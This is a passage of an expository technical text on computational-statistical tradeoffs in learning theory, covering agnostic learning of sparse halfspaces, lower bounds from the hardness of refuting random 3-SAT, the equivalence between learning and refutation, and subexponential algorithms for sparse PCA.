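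Without noise, the problem is easy. If some halfspace labels every example correctly, each example (x, y) gives the condition

y(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b) ≥ 1,

which is linear in the unknown weights and offset. Linear programming, a standard fast method for systems of linear inequalities, finds a solution to all the conditions at once. With noisy labels, the conditions usually contradict one another, and the learner would have to violate as few as possible. Daniely (2015), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, notes that this is NP-hard for general inputs. A linear program can minimise the total size of the violations instead, but a few badly violated conditions can then pull the solution far from the halfspace with the fewest errors.

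### The limit without regard to time

The number of examples needed to learn a class of rules depends on its VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

Halfspaces can do this for d + 1 inputs, namely the all-zero vector and the d vectors with a single 1. The halfspace with b = y₀/2 and wᵢ = yᵢ gives the all-zero vector the label y₀. It gives the i-th of the other vectors the label yᵢ, because the weighted sum for that vector is yᵢ + y₀/2, which has the same sign as yᵢ. No set of d + 2 inputs works, because any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, and no halfspace can separate those groups. The VC dimension is therefore d + 1 for every k ≥ 1.

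For a class of VC dimension V, choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the sample gets within ε of the best error in the class with on the order of V/ε² examples, as Zou (2026) recalls in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*. For halfspaces over d-dimensional sparse vectors, this gives d/ε².

No learner can succeed on every distribution with substantially fewer examples. Suppose the examples are spread evenly over the d + 1 inputs above. For each input, one of the two labels has probability 1/2 + 2ε, and nothing learned about one input helps with another. Choosing the less likely label raises the error on that input by 4ε, so a predictor whose average error is within ε of the best possible must choose the more likely label for at least three quarters of the inputs. Finding the more likely label for one input takes on the order of 1/ε² examples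 of that input, so the learner needs on the order of d/ε² examples in total.

Learning takes fewer examples when there is less noise. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) constructs a learner whose excess error is of order √(rV/n) + V/n, where r is the error of the best rule. This is the best possible guarantee in terms of r, V and n. When r is zero, on the order of V/ε examples are therefore enough. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples instead of 100,000.

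These figures don't account for computing time. With 1,000 features, halfspaces can label 100,000 inputs in up to about 10^2,400 different ways, too many to try. A small k shortens the search in sparse PCA but not here, because each candidate halfspace has d free weights regardless of k. A small k does limit the number of possible inputs, and the known efficient learners use that limit.

### A table of majority labels

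The simplest efficient learner for k = 3 stores a table with one entry for every possible input. Each entry is the majority label among the training examples with that input, or 1 if there are none.

For large d, there are about 4d³/3 possible inputs, because there are about d³/6 ways to choose three positions and eight ways to choose their signs. For d = 1,000, the exact number is 1,331,336,001, including inputs with fewer than three non-zero entries. Daniely and colleagues put the number below d³, which is slightly too low, but a constant factor does not affect the argument.

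Tables can label the inputs in every possible way, so the VC dimension of the class of all tables equals the number of inputs, which is on the order of d³. The table learner therefore needs on the order of d³/ε² examples to get an error at most ε above that of the best table. Every halfspace can be written as a table, so the same guarantee holds against the best halfspace.

The table needs so many examples because it doesn't use the label of one input to predict the label of any other. If 100,000 examples are spread evenly over the 1.3 billion possible inputs, they fill less than 0.01% of the entries, and the labels for the rest are guesses. A halfspace can label a new search query because it has a weight for each word. The table is small enough to store easily, since 1.3 billion one-bit entries take up about 170 megabytes.

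For any fixed k, the same method takes polynomial time and needs on the order of d^k/ε² examples. It fails for dense inputs, whose entries are all 1 or −1, because there are 2^d of them. Extra data may not help there. Assuming that random parity equations are hard to refute strongly, Daniely (2015) proved that no efficient learner can do noticeably better than guessing on dense inputs, even if some halfspace is almost always right. According to *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026), researchers have turned to particular input distributions, such as Gaussian ones, because the general problem is hard.

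### Two non-zero entries

For k = 1 there are only 2d + 1 inputs, so the table matches the statistical limit. For k = 2 the table needs about d²/ε² examples, but a better method needs close to d/ε².

Take the inputs that represent matches, with one entry equal to 1 and another equal to −1. The predictions of a halfspace for these inputs form a d × d matrix W with entries

Wᵢⱼ = sign(wᵢ − wⱼ + b).

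If the rows and columns are in order of decreasing weight, each row consists of −1s up to some column and 1s after it. The switch stays in place or moves right from one row to the next. There are far fewer such threshold matrices than arbitrary ±1 tables with d² entries.

*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Online Matrix Prediction* (Hazan, Kale and Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) introduced a way to measure this freedom. It uses a 2d × 2d matrix with W in the top right corner, the transpose of W in the bottom left corner, and zeros elsewhere. W is β-decomposable if this larger matrix equals P − N, where P and N are positive semidefinite matrices with diagonal entries of at most β.

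The entries of a positive semidefinite matrix are the inner products of a list of vectors, and its diagonal entries are the vectors' squared lengths. W is therefore β-decomposable exactly when there is a vector rᵢ for each row and a vector cⱼ for each column, all of squared length at most 2β, such that Wᵢⱼ = rᵢ · cⱼ for every entry. Some matrices with entries 1 and −1 need vectors whose squared length is of order √d, while threshold matrices need only order log d.

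To see why, consider the simplest threshold matrix, with 1 wherever i ≤ j and 0 elsewhere, and let d be a power of 2. The recursive proof by Hazan and colleagues amounts to the following construction:

1. Split the list of players into a top half and a bottom half, and create one coordinate for this split. Set it to 1 in the row vectors of the top half and in the column vectors of the bottom half, and to 0 in all the others.
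2. Split each half in the same way, with a new coordinate for each split, and continue until every group contains a single player.
3. Create one more coordinate for each player, and set it to 1 in that player's own row and column vectors.

If player i comes before player j, exactly one split puts i in the top half and j in the bottom half, so rᵢ · cⱼ = 1. If i comes after j, no split does, so the product is 0. The last step makes the diagonal entries 1.

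With four players, the first split produces the four 1s in the top right quarter of the matrix. The next two splits produce one 1 each, and the last step produces the four 1s on the diagonal. Each vector has at most one non-zero coordinate per round of splitting and one from the last step, so its squared length is at most log₂ d + 1. For 1,024 players, this bound is 11.

Repeating or deleting rows and columns of this matrix gives the other threshold matrices. This only reuses or discards vectors, so none of them gets longer. Changing the 0s to −1s loosens the bound by only a constant factor. Hazan and colleagues also showed that the logarithm cannot be removed for this matrix.

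The learner does not need to know the order of the players, because reordering the rows and columns only reorders the vectors. It searches among all matrices that are β-decomposable for a β of order log d. These matrices form a convex set, so the learner can search them efficiently, much as with the semidefinite relaxation of sparse PCA. Finding the ranking that best fits a list of match results is NP-hard, and Hazan and colleagues write that many people thought it intractable to match that ranking's accuracy. Their algorithm avoids this obstacle because the matrix it learns need not correspond to any ranking.

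The algorithm goes through the examples one at a time. It keeps a current P and N, predicts a label from their difference, adjusts both once it sees the true label, and then moves them back into the allowed set. Its average error over n examples exceeds that of the best allowed matrix by at most order

√(β² d log d / n).

A standard conversion turns this into a learner that needs on the order of β² d log d/ε² random examples. With β of order log d, that is on the order of d log³ d/ε². Two of the three logarithms come from β² and the third from the algorithm.

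To handle all inputs with k = 2, Daniely and colleagues divide them into five groups according to the sum of their entries and learn each group separately. For inputs with two equal non-zero entries, the prediction is sign(wᵢ + wⱼ + b) or sign(b − wᵢ − wⱼ), which also gives threshold matrices. Inputs with a single non-zero entry are few enough that their labels can be stored in a table.

The efficient learner for k = 2 thus needs at most about log³ d times as many examples as exhaustive search. This factor is about 330 for d = 1,000, but it grows more slowly than any positive power of d.

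### Three non-zero entries

The better algorithm for k = 3 reduces the problem to k = 2. It groups the examples by the position and sign of their first non-zero entry.

With search queries, one group could contain all queries whose alphabetically first word is "cheap", such as "cheap flights Lisbon". Within this group, "cheap" always adds the same amount to the weighted sum, so its weight can join the offset:

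h(x) = sign(w_flights + w_Lisbon + (b + w_cheap)).

This is a halfspace over inputs with two non-zero entries, so the method for k = 2 applies. There are about 2d groups, and each needs on the order of d log³ d/ε² examples, for a total of order d² log³ d/ε².

This total is enough even if some groups are rare. Let D/ε² be the number of examples that a single group needs for an excess error of ε. A group with a share α of the n examples has an excess error of about √(D/(αn)), which adds α times that amount, or √(αD/n), to the overall error. The sum over g groups is largest when all the shares are equal, where it is √(gD/n). So gD/ε² examples are enough for an overall excess error of about ε.

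The extra factor of d arises because this learner in effect estimates the influence of a word such as "Lisbon" separately in every group, whereas a halfspace has a single weight for it. The resulting predictor is generally not a halfspace. The same approach extends to larger k by fixing the first k − 2 non-zero entries, and then needs about d^(k−1)/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors. A reviewer of the paper by Daniely and colleagues suggested this extension.

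The table shows the sample sizes for k = 3, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, with constants and logarithms dropped.

| Learner | Order of sample size | Examples | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search over halfspaces | d/ε² | 100 thousand | No |
| Reduction to k = 2 | d²/ε² | 100 million | Yes |
| Table of majority labels | d³/ε² | 100 billion | Yes |

At this size, the logarithms remove most of the second method's advantage. With log³ d included, it needs about 33 billion examples, while the table needs 133 billion, based on the exact count of inputs. The second method is also far slower. Hazan and colleagues estimate that it takes about d³ steps per example, or some 10¹⁹ steps in total, while the table learner makes one update per example. With a million features, the second method would need several hundred times fewer examples than the table.

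Daniely and colleagues conjecture that an efficient learner needs only about d^1.5/ε² examples, or about 3 million here. They also prove that, if Feige's hypothesis holds, no efficient learner can succeed with only a constant multiple of d/ε² examples.

### The freedom to choose a representation

Both efficient learners work by using predictors that are not halfspaces. One replaces the weights with a table, and the other replaces them with a collection of matrices.

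*Agnostic Learning by Refuting* (Kothari and Livni, 2017) gives a standard example of how much this freedom can matter. Each rule consists of three lists of conditions on d Boolean features, and the label is positive if all the conditions on at least one list hold. Unless NP-hard problems have fast randomised algorithms, no efficient learner can always return a good rule of this form, even without noise. But every such rule is equivalent to a single list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "A or B or C" with one condition taken from each of the original lists. There are about (2d)³ possible conditions of this kind, so an efficient learner can start with all of them and delete each one that a positive example violates.

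This freedom makes lower bounds harder to prove. A hardness proof for proper learners can use the weights of the returned halfspace. For instance, the proof can translate a logical formula into examples so that positive weights stand for true variables and negative weights for false ones. A halfspace with few errors then yields an assignment that satisfies many clauses. An improper learner might return a table that fits the examples even though no good assignment exists, so we could not infer anything about the formula from its low error.

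Sparse PCA avoids this difficulty because a detection test must answer yes or no, and that answer also shows whether the original graph contains a clique. In 2013, nobody had managed to derive the hardness of improper learning from NP-hardness, as Daniely and colleagues told their reviewers.

Kothari and Livni later described what a lower bound for improper learners has to establish. For a given distribution of inputs, they consider tests that distinguish coin-flip labels from labels that correlate with some rule in the class. Any efficient agnostic learner gives an efficient test, which trains the learner on half of the examples and checks whether the resulting predictor beats chance on the other half. No predictor can do that reliably if the labels are coin flips. Conversely, an efficient test that uses m examples gives an efficient learner that uses on the order of m³/ε² examples. Because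 of the cube, this converse is too weak to settle how much data sparse halfspaces need. A test that worked with d^1.5 examples would give a learner that needs about d^4.5, more than the table needs.

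## How does the hardness of refuting 3-SAT limit fast learning of sparse halfspaces?

Daniely and colleagues derived their lower bound for sparse halfspaces from the hardness of refutation. They turn a logical formula into a set of labelled examples, train the learner on a small part of the set, and measure its error on the whole set. The error must be high when the formula is random, because the labels are then random too, and low when some assignment satisfies nearly all the clauses. A fast learner that needs few examples could therefore refute random formulas, which Feige's hypothesis rules out.

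### From ordinary clauses to majority clauses

The proof uses majority clauses, which hold if at least two of their three literals are true, whereas ordinary 3-SAT clauses need only one true literal. A fixed assignment satisfies a random majority clause with probability 1/2, and on a large random formula no assignment does much better. With 4,000 clauses per variable, for example, it is very unlikely that any assignment satisfies more than 51% of them.

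Daniely and colleagues rely on a result from Feige's 2002 paper. If his hypothesis holds, no efficient algorithm can distinguish random majority formulas from those in which some assignment satisfies nearly 3/4 of the clauses. They state this without proof, but Feige and colleagues later published the underlying calculation for assignments that satisfy every ordinary clause. The calculation extends easily to assignments that violate a few.

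The calculation uses the same two fast checks on the 3-SAT formula as Feige and Ofek's refutation algorithm. The first check confirms that every assignment makes about half of all the literals false, an average of 3/2 per clause. Let p₀, p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the fractions of clauses with zero, one, two and three true literals. Then

3p₀ + 2p₁ + p₂ ≈ 3/2.

The second check limits how many clauses can have a mixture of true and false literals. It starts with a d × d matrix M of zeros. For each pair of variables in each clause, it adds 1/2 to the pair's two entries if exactly one of the variables is negated, and subtracts 1/2 otherwise. Now write an assignment as a vector x of 1s and −1s. A clause with mixed literals contributes 1 to xᵀMx, and a clause whose literals are all true or all false contributes −3. If a fraction q of the βd clauses are mixed, the total is βd(4q − 3). This cannot exceed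 d times the largest eigenvalue λ of M, so

q ≤ 3/4 + λ/(4β).

For a random formula, λ is of order √β, provided that the algorithm makes allowance for the few variables that occur unusually often. The mixed clauses are those with one or two true literals, so p₁ + p₂ is at most about 3/4. Subtracting this from the equation above gives

3p₀ + p₁ ≥ 3/4, approximately.

An assignment that satisfies nearly every clause has p₀ close to zero, so it makes exactly one literal true in about 3/4 of the clauses. Flipping every variable gives those clauses two true literals, so the flipped assignment satisfies about 3/4 of all clauses when we read them as majority clauses.

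The error in each check shrinks as the density β grows. By a rough calculation, it is at most 0.7/√β, or about 0.002 at 100,000 clauses per variable. If an assignment satisfies 99.9% of the clauses in a formula this dense, its reverse satisfies at least 74% of the majority clauses.

An algorithm that recognises majority formulas of value 0.74 would therefore let us refute random 3-SAT formulas. We would run the two checks, answer "exceptional" if the formula fails either, and otherwise pass the same clauses to the majority algorithm. A random formula passes both checks, and the majority algorithm also classifies it as random.

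This method cannot reach a fraction above 3/4. In a formula that passes the first check, any assignment makes about 3/2 literals per clause true on average. A satisfied majority clause has at least two true literals, so no assignment can satisfy much more than 3/4 of the majority clauses.

### From a majority clause to a labelled example

Each majority clause becomes one example with d features, one per variable. A feature is 1 if its variable occurs in the clause without negation, −1 if it occurs with negation, and 0 if it does not occur. The label starts as 1, and then, with probability 1/2, the signs of both the features and the label are reversed.

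Daniely and colleagues give an example with six variables and a clause that requires at least two of "not x₂", "x₃" and "x₆" to be true. Before the coin toss, the input is (0, −1, 1, 0, 0, 1) and the label is 1. If the coin calls for a reversal, the input becomes (0, 1, −1, 0, 0, −1) and the label becomes −1.

An assignment corresponds to a halfspace with offset 0 whose weight wᵢ is 1 if variable i is true and −1 if it is false. For the unreversed input above, the weighted sum is

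−w₂ + w₃ + w₆.

Each term is 1 if the literal is true and −1 if it is false. The sum is never zero, and it is positive exactly when at least two literals are true. So the halfspace predicts the label 1 correctly exactly when the assignment satisfies the clause. A reversal changes the sign of both the sum and the label, so the same condition applies. Over the whole formula, the halfspace's error equals the fraction of majority clauses that the assignment violates.

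The coin tosses make the labels unpredictable when the formula is random. For example, the input (0, 1, −1, 0, 0, −1) can come from the clause above with a reversal and label −1, or from the clause with the literals "x₂", "not x₃" and "not x₆" without a reversal and with label 1. Both clauses are equally likely in a random formula, so the input gives no information about its label.

This construction does not work with ordinary clauses. Without reversals, every label would be 1, so a predictor that always answers 1 would make no errors. Reversals would not help, because an ordinary clause can hold for both an assignment and its reverse. For example, if an assignment makes two of the three literals true, its reverse still makes one true. A majority clause holds for exactly one of the two, which is why the proof needs Feige's result first.

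### Training on one clause in a hundred

Suppose that an efficient learner needs only Cd/ε² examples, for some constant C. With ε = 0.01, that is 10,000·Cd examples. Feige's hypothesis covers every large constant density, so we can consider formulas with a million times C clauses per variable, a hundred times as many clauses as the learner needs examples. The refutation algorithm has four steps:

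1. Convert every clause into a labelled example, with a separate coin toss for each.
2. Draw examples at random from this set, with repetition, until there are 1% as many as there are clauses.
3. Train the learner on the drawn examples.
4. Measure the error of its predictor on the full set. Answer "exceptional" if the error is at most 3/8, and "typical" otherwise.

Drawing with repetition matters because the learner's guarantee assumes independent examples from a fixed distribution, here the uniform distribution over the full set.

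If some assignment satisfies at least 74% of the majority clauses, the corresponding halfspace has an error of at most 0.26. With probability at least 9/10, the learner must come within 0.01 of the best halfspace's error, so its predictor then has an error of at most 0.27. This is below 3/8, so the algorithm answers "exceptional".

If the formula is random, at least 99% of the examples played no part in the training. Their labels are coin flips that are independent of the predictor, so the error on them is close to 1/2. With a million clauses per variable, the probability that it falls below 0.49 is at most e^(−198d). Even if the predictor makes no errors on the other examples, its overall error is at least

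0.99 × 0.49 ≈ 0.485,

and the algorithm answers "typical". It would therefore refute random formulas, which contradicts the hypothesis.

The gap between 0.27 and 0.485 is larger than the proof needs. With a threshold higher than 3/8, the same argument applies to a learner with an excess error of 0.2. Under Feige's hypothesis, therefore, no efficient learner with only a constant multiple of d examples can reliably get its error down to 46%, even when some halfspace has an error of 26%.

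### Why the freedom to return any predictor does not help

For a proper learner, the proof would not need random formulas, because the weights of the halfspace it returns would give an assignment. Daniely and colleagues note that this kind of argument shows proper learning is intractable unless all NP problems have fast randomised algorithms.

An improper learner can return any fast program, such as a table or a collection of matrices. This freedom does not help on a random formula, because the training examples contain no information about the labels of the other examples. Unlimited computing time would not help either. The proof uses the limit on computing time only to conclude that the refutation algorithm is fast.

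The argument depends on the learner seeing few of the clauses. Suppose it draws as many examples as there are clauses. Because some clauses come up more than once, about 37% never come up. A learner can memorize the labels it has seen and guess the rest, which gives an overall error of about 18% even on a random formula. The algorithm would then wrongly answer "exceptional".

Measuring the error only on clauses the learner has not seen does not solve this problem, because when the formula has a good assignment, the learner's guarantee bounds the average error over all clauses. A learner that stores 63% of the labels and guesses the rest meets the guarantee with an error of 18%, but does no better than chance on the unseen clauses.

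For small ε, the two cases stay distinguishable only if the learner draws fewer than about two thirds as many examples as there are clauses. So to rule out learners that use n examples, the proof needs hard-to-refute formulas with more than n clauses.

### The theorem and its range

If Feige's hypothesis holds, no efficient algorithm can learn halfspaces over 3-sparse vectors with only a constant multiple of d/ε² examples. Daniely and colleagues also prove a version for each μ between 0 and 1/2. If random formulas with a constant multiple of d^(1+μ) clauses are hard to refute in the same sense, then no efficient algorithm can learn these halfspaces with only a constant multiple of d^(1+μ)/ε² examples. Known efficient algorithms refute formulas with slightly more than d^1.5 clauses, so this method cannot rule out learners that use more than about d^1.5/ε² examples.

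The result extends to every k above 3, because vectors with three non-zero entries also count as k-sparse. It holds even if the learner only has to compete with halfspaces whose weights are all 1 or −1 and whose offset is 0. There are 2^d of these, so exhaustive search still needs only on the order of d/ε² examples.

The proof fixes ε at 0.01, which makes a quantity such as d/ε⁴ a constant multiple of d, so the proof also rules out learners that use that many examples. It doesn't show how the number of examples must grow as ε shrinks.

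As with sparse PCA, the constants make the proof irrelevant to data sets of ordinary size. Known algorithms refute formulas once the density β reaches about √d, so refutation can be hard at density β only if d is much larger than β². If β were a million, d would have to exceed 10¹². Using ε = 0.1 and training on 10% of the clauses would reduce β to about 1,000 and the required d to about a million.

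The theorem applies to learners that must succeed on every distribution of examples. It does not rule out a fast learner that works only when the inputs are evenly spread or the label errors are random.

Learning is much easier here when label errors are random than when they are adversarial. Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed, the weights are 1 or −1, and each label is independently wrong with probability 1/4. For each feature, we can average the product of the label and the feature's value over the examples in which the feature is not zero. This average is close to 1/4 if the weight is 1 and −1/4 if it is −1, so on the order of d log d examples are enough to find all the weights.

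In the formulas from the proof, the best halfspace is also wrong on about 1/4 of the examples, but these are exactly the clauses in which all three literals are false. Each correctly labelled clause has two true literals and one false one, so it contributes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 to the evidence for the weights. Each wrongly labelled clause contributes −3. There are three times as many correct labels, so the contributions cancel and the averages give no information about the weights.

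### Learning as refutation

The proof uses a few properties of halfspaces to create the examples, but its way of testing the learner would work for any class of rules. This is the easy direction, from learner to test, of the equivalence that Kothari and Livni proved between agnostic learners and tests that distinguish coin-flip labels from labels that correlate with some rule. Building a learner from a test is more surprising, because a test only distinguishes structure from noise and returns no predictor.

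Their construction starts from a test that takes m examples and outputs "structure" with probability at least 2/3 when the labels correlate with a rule, and at most 1/3 when they are coin flips. If coin flips replace the real labels one at a time, the probability of outputting "structure" falls by at least 1/3 over all m replacements, so the replacement at some position lowers it by at least 1/(3m). The test's output must then depend slightly on whether the label at that position is real.

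To predict the label of a new input, the learner puts the input in that position and runs the test once with label 1 and once with label −1. If the test outputs "structure" for only one label, the learner predicts that label, and otherwise it guesses. The learner does not know which position to use, but it can try them all and keep the predictor that does best on fresh examples.

This predictor is barely better than guessing, with an accuracy of about 50.03% for m = 1,000. Boosting, a standard technique for combining many weak predictors into a strong one, raises the accuracy. It takes on the order of m²/ε² runs of the test, each with m examples, for a total of about m³/ε² examples.

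Salil Vadhan independently proved a similar equivalence in 2017 for learning without noise, where the test has to distinguish labels chosen by coin flips from labels that some rule fits perfectly. As Kothari and Livni explain, boosting for noiseless data changes the distribution of the inputs, so Vadhan's equivalence covers only learners that succeed on every distribution. Boosting for agnostic learning can change only the labels, so Kothari and Livni's equivalence holds for each input distribution separately. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (Li, Ren and Zhong, 2026) extends Vadhan's equivalence to agnostic learning, with strong refutation in place of ordinary refutation.

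The equivalence also means that any proof that improper agnostic learning of a class is hard, whatever assumption it starts from, also proves that the corresponding refutation problem is hard.

### DNF formulas and halfspaces in general

Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz soon applied the method to other kinds of constraint and other classes of rules. According to Allen and colleagues, a 2014 paper by the three derived the hardness of three tasks:

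- learning DNF formulas, which label an input positive if all the conditions on at least one of several lists hold
- learning intersections of four halfspaces, which label an input positive if all four halfspaces do
- agnostic learning of halfspaces with an error of at most a fixed multiple of the best halfspace's error, plus ε.

The paper relied on a broad new assumption about random constraints, but Allen and colleagues refuted that assumption. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz then proved the result for DNF formulas again, using the hardness of refuting random K-SAT, the version of 3-SAT with K literals per clause. By contrast, an efficient improper learner can handle the formulas with only three lists from the previous section.

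These results rule out efficient learning with any polynomial number of examples, so they do not describe a tradeoff. The hardness of refuting 3-SAT cannot give such a result, because 3-SAT formulas become easy to refute at about d^1.5 clauses. In his 2015 paper on halfspaces over dense inputs, Daniely instead used parity constraints on K variables, which known algorithms need about d^(K/2) constraints to refute. He assumed that refutation stays hard at d^(c√K log K) constraints for some constant c > 0. This exponent grows without limit as K increases, so there are enough constraints to supply a learner with any polynomial number of examples.

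The 2015 result also covers problems with little noise. The 2013 proof produces data on which the best ±1-weight halfspace errs about a quarter of the time, and by the literal count this error cannot be much lower. Daniely showed that, for any fixed positive constant, learning stays hard even when some halfspace has an error below it. The best efficient algorithms he knew of beat guessing only if some halfspace errs at most about (log d)/d of the time, which is far below any fixed constant when d is large. Under a stronger assumption about parity constraints, he extended the hardness to errors that shrink as d grows, but more slowly than any power of 1/d. This still left a wide range of errors between his lower bound and the known methods.

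### Are d^1.5 examples enough?

Under their strongest hardness assumptions, Daniely and colleagues rule out efficient learners that use clearly fewer than d^1.5/ε² examples. They conjecture that this number is enough, up to logarithmic factors. No proof for all halfspaces seems to have appeared, but two later results support the conjecture.

The first concerns tensor completion, which Barak and Moitra (2016) study in *Noisy Tensor Completion via the Sum-of-Squares Hierarchy*. The learner sees a few entries of a three-dimensional table, at random positions and possibly with errors, and has to predict the rest. The table might record how much each user enjoys each activity at each time of the year. Prediction is possible because the table is close to a sum of a few components, each the product of one number for the user, one for the activity and one for the time.

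If each dimension has d values, one can treat the table as d separate matrices and complete each with known methods, which takes about d² observations in total. The learner for sparse halfspaces similarly needs a factor of d more examples because it groups them by their first non-zero entry. Barak and Moitra's method uses the connections between the matrices and needs only d^1.5 observations, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of components is small.

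Barak and Moitra derived their algorithm from refutation. It searches a convex set of tables, described by a large semidefinite program, for one that fits the observations. It needs enough observations that no table in the set fits coin flips well, because otherwise a good fit would prove nothing. Showing that no table fits coin flips is a refutation task, and the analysis of an algorithm for strongly refuting 3-SAT gives the bound of d^1.5 observations. Barak and Moitra also show that any fast method of this type that needed only d^(1.5−c) observations, for some c > 0, would refute random 3-SAT formulas with about that many clauses.

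The halfspaces from the lower bound fit this framework. If a, b and c are each 1 or −1, their majority is

(a + b + c − abc)/2.

The predictions of a halfspace with weights 1 and −1 on three-variable inputs form a table with only four components. When the inputs are evenly spread, Barak and Moitra's approach should learn these halfspaces from about d^1.5 examples.

The conjecture, however, concerns every distribution of inputs. *Strongly refuting all semi-random Boolean CSPs* (Abascal, Guruswami and Kothari, 2020) removed the corresponding restriction from refutation. It gives an algorithm that strongly refutes parity equations in three variables when an adversary chooses the variables and only the right-hand sides are random. The algorithm needs d^1.5 equations, up to logarithmic factors, as in the fully random case. Earlier methods could exploit randomly chosen variables, but when the variables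 were arbitrary and each equation had an odd number of them, these methods needed about √d times as many equations.

A semidefinite program also captures this algorithm, so Barak and Moitra's reasoning suggests that about d^1.5 examples, times powers of log d and 1/ε, are enough to learn halfspaces with weights 1 and −1 under every distribution. The majority formula does not apply to halfspaces with arbitrary weights, and the conjecture appears to be open for those.

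## Why does extra data make computation cheaper, and does it happen in practice?

Extra data reduces computation mainly by making weak signals detectable. A sparse direction of high variance leaves a faint trace in every small group of the features it involves, and a dense random formula contains contradictions among a few of its clauses. With enough data, an algorithm can find these traces by checking small groups one at a time, but as the data shrink, noise hides them and the algorithm has to search through larger combinations. Sparse PCA and random 3-SAT both have algorithms for all the intermediate amounts of data, so the running time falls steadily as the data grow.

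### Searching for part of a sparse direction

Exhaustive search for a sparse direction tests every set of k features, and diagonal thresholding tests each feature alone. An algorithm can also test every group of s features, for any s between 1 and k. Suppose v spreads its weight evenly over k features, and u is a direction with equal-sized weights on s of those features, with signs matching those of v. The group contains a share s/k of the spike, so the variance along u is 1 + θs/k.

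There are at most (2d)^s ways to choose s features and their signs. In pure noise, the largest sample variance among all these directions exceeds 1 by about 2√(s log d/n). The signal grows in proportion to s and the noise only in proportion to √s, so a larger group stands out more clearly. The test works if

θs/k > 2√(s log d/n), or n > 4k² log d/(sθ²).

Testing groups of s features therefore needs only 1/s as many examples as diagonal thresholding, but takes about d^s steps. The table shows sample sizes and step counts for k = 50, θ = 0.5 and a million features, ignoring constant factors in the sample size.

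| Group size s | Examples | Groups to test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (diagonal thresholding) | 138,000 | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 69,000 | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| 3 | 46,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 5 | 28,000 | 8 × 10²⁷ |
| 10 | 14,000 | 3 × 10⁵³ |
| 50 (exhaustive search) | 2,800 | 3 × 10²³⁵ |

With n examples, the groups need about k² log d/(nθ²) features, so the running time is roughly

exp(k² (log d)²/(nθ²)).

Doubling the number of examples halves the exponent, which reduces the running time to about its square root. In the table, increasing the examples from 14,000 to 28,000 cuts the number of groups from 3 × 10⁵³ to 8 × 10²⁷.

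A real computer can run only the searches at the top of the table. At a billion groups per second, testing all pairs takes about eight minutes and testing all triples takes five years. In this case, covariance thresholding needs about 60,000 examples, fewer than the search over pairs, so a longer search can save few examples.

*Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2019) proved that the group search works on Gaussian data. With equal weights, the proof requires groups of at least 25k² log d/(nθ²) features, and the false-alarm and miss probabilities then sum to less than 2/d^(s/2). The weights may also differ by a constant factor, but the groups must then be larger.

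The group search can also find the whole direction. Ding and colleagues split the data in half and use the first half to find the group with the largest sample variance. In the second half, they compute each feature's covariance with the group's score and keep the features for which it is large. A spike feature varies together with all the spike features in the group, so it stands out even if noise hides its correlation with any one of them. This step checks only d features and works with the same number of examples, up to a constant factor.

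The reduction in computation is largest for intermediate sparsity. If n is proportional to d, and θ is a constant just too small for ordinary PCA to work, the group search takes about exp(k²/d) steps and exhaustive search takes about exp(k), ignoring logarithms. For k = d^0.75, the exponents are d^0.5 and d^0.75 respectively.

Ding and colleagues also give evidence that no algorithm can do much better when n is too small for ordinary PCA. They study tests that compute a polynomial of the data, such as the sample variance of one feature, which has degree 2. Polynomials of higher degree can combine more features but take longer to compute. They prove that polynomials of degree up to about k²/(nθ²) cannot reliably separate spiked data from noise. In many statistical problems, polynomials of degree D perform about as well as the best known algorithms that take d^D steps, up to logarithms in the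 exponent. If that pattern holds here, the group search is close to the best possible, because its groups have k² log d/(nθ²) features, which exceeds that degree by a factor of only about log d.

Researchers had conjectured that the rule holds for all algorithms on any sufficiently symmetric and noisy problem. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) disproved one general version, and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) disproved the standard version for polynomial time. The calculation for sparse PCA therefore limits a large family of methods but does not rule out a faster algorithm of another kind.

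In some problems, extra data has little effect on the running time until the number of examples crosses a threshold, where the time drops suddenly. This happens in sparse PCA when k is a fixed fraction of d. With slightly fewer than d/θ² examples, the group search takes a number of steps exponential in d, up to logarithms in the exponent. With slightly more, ordinary PCA finds the spike in polynomial time. Ding and colleagues mention the same kind of jump in a model of communities in networks.

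### Small contradictions in random formulas

In random 3-SAT, the clauses correspond to the examples. With d² clauses, fixing a single variable leaves enough two-literal clauses for a contradiction. With fewer clauses, say βd, an algorithm can fix more variables. Fixing t variables leaves about 3βt/2 two-literal clauses, which is enough once t is a large multiple of d/β. The algorithm has to try all 2^t settings, so its running time is exponential in d/β.

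Feige and colleagues knew of no refutation algorithm with a better proven running time for β below √d, and they reduced the exponent to about d/β². As in Feige and Ofek's method, a satisfying assignment makes an odd number of literals true in nearly every clause, here with at most about d√β exceptions. The algorithm treats each clause as a parity equation and looks for small groups of equations that contradict one another.

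For example, take four clauses with the variables (x₁, x₂, x₃), (x₁, x₄, x₅), (x₂, x₄, x₆) and (x₃, x₅, x₆), where exactly one of the twelve literals is negated. Each variable occurs twice, so adding the four equations modulo 2 cancels all the variables. The negation leaves a 1 on the left, while the right-hand sides add up to 4, which is 0 modulo 2, so no assignment makes an odd number of literals true in each clause. The same argument works for any group of clauses in which every variable occurs an even number of times and the number of negated literals is odd.

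Denser formulas contain smaller groups of this kind. By a rough count, a random formula with d variables and density β has about (3.2β√(g/d))^g groups of g clauses in which every variable occurs an even number of times, and about half of these groups are contradictory. The count becomes large once g exceeds about d/(10β²). With a million variables, this happens at roughly 1,000 clauses when the density is 10, and at roughly 10 clauses when it is 100. At densities around √d, groups of a few clauses are enough, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find all of them.

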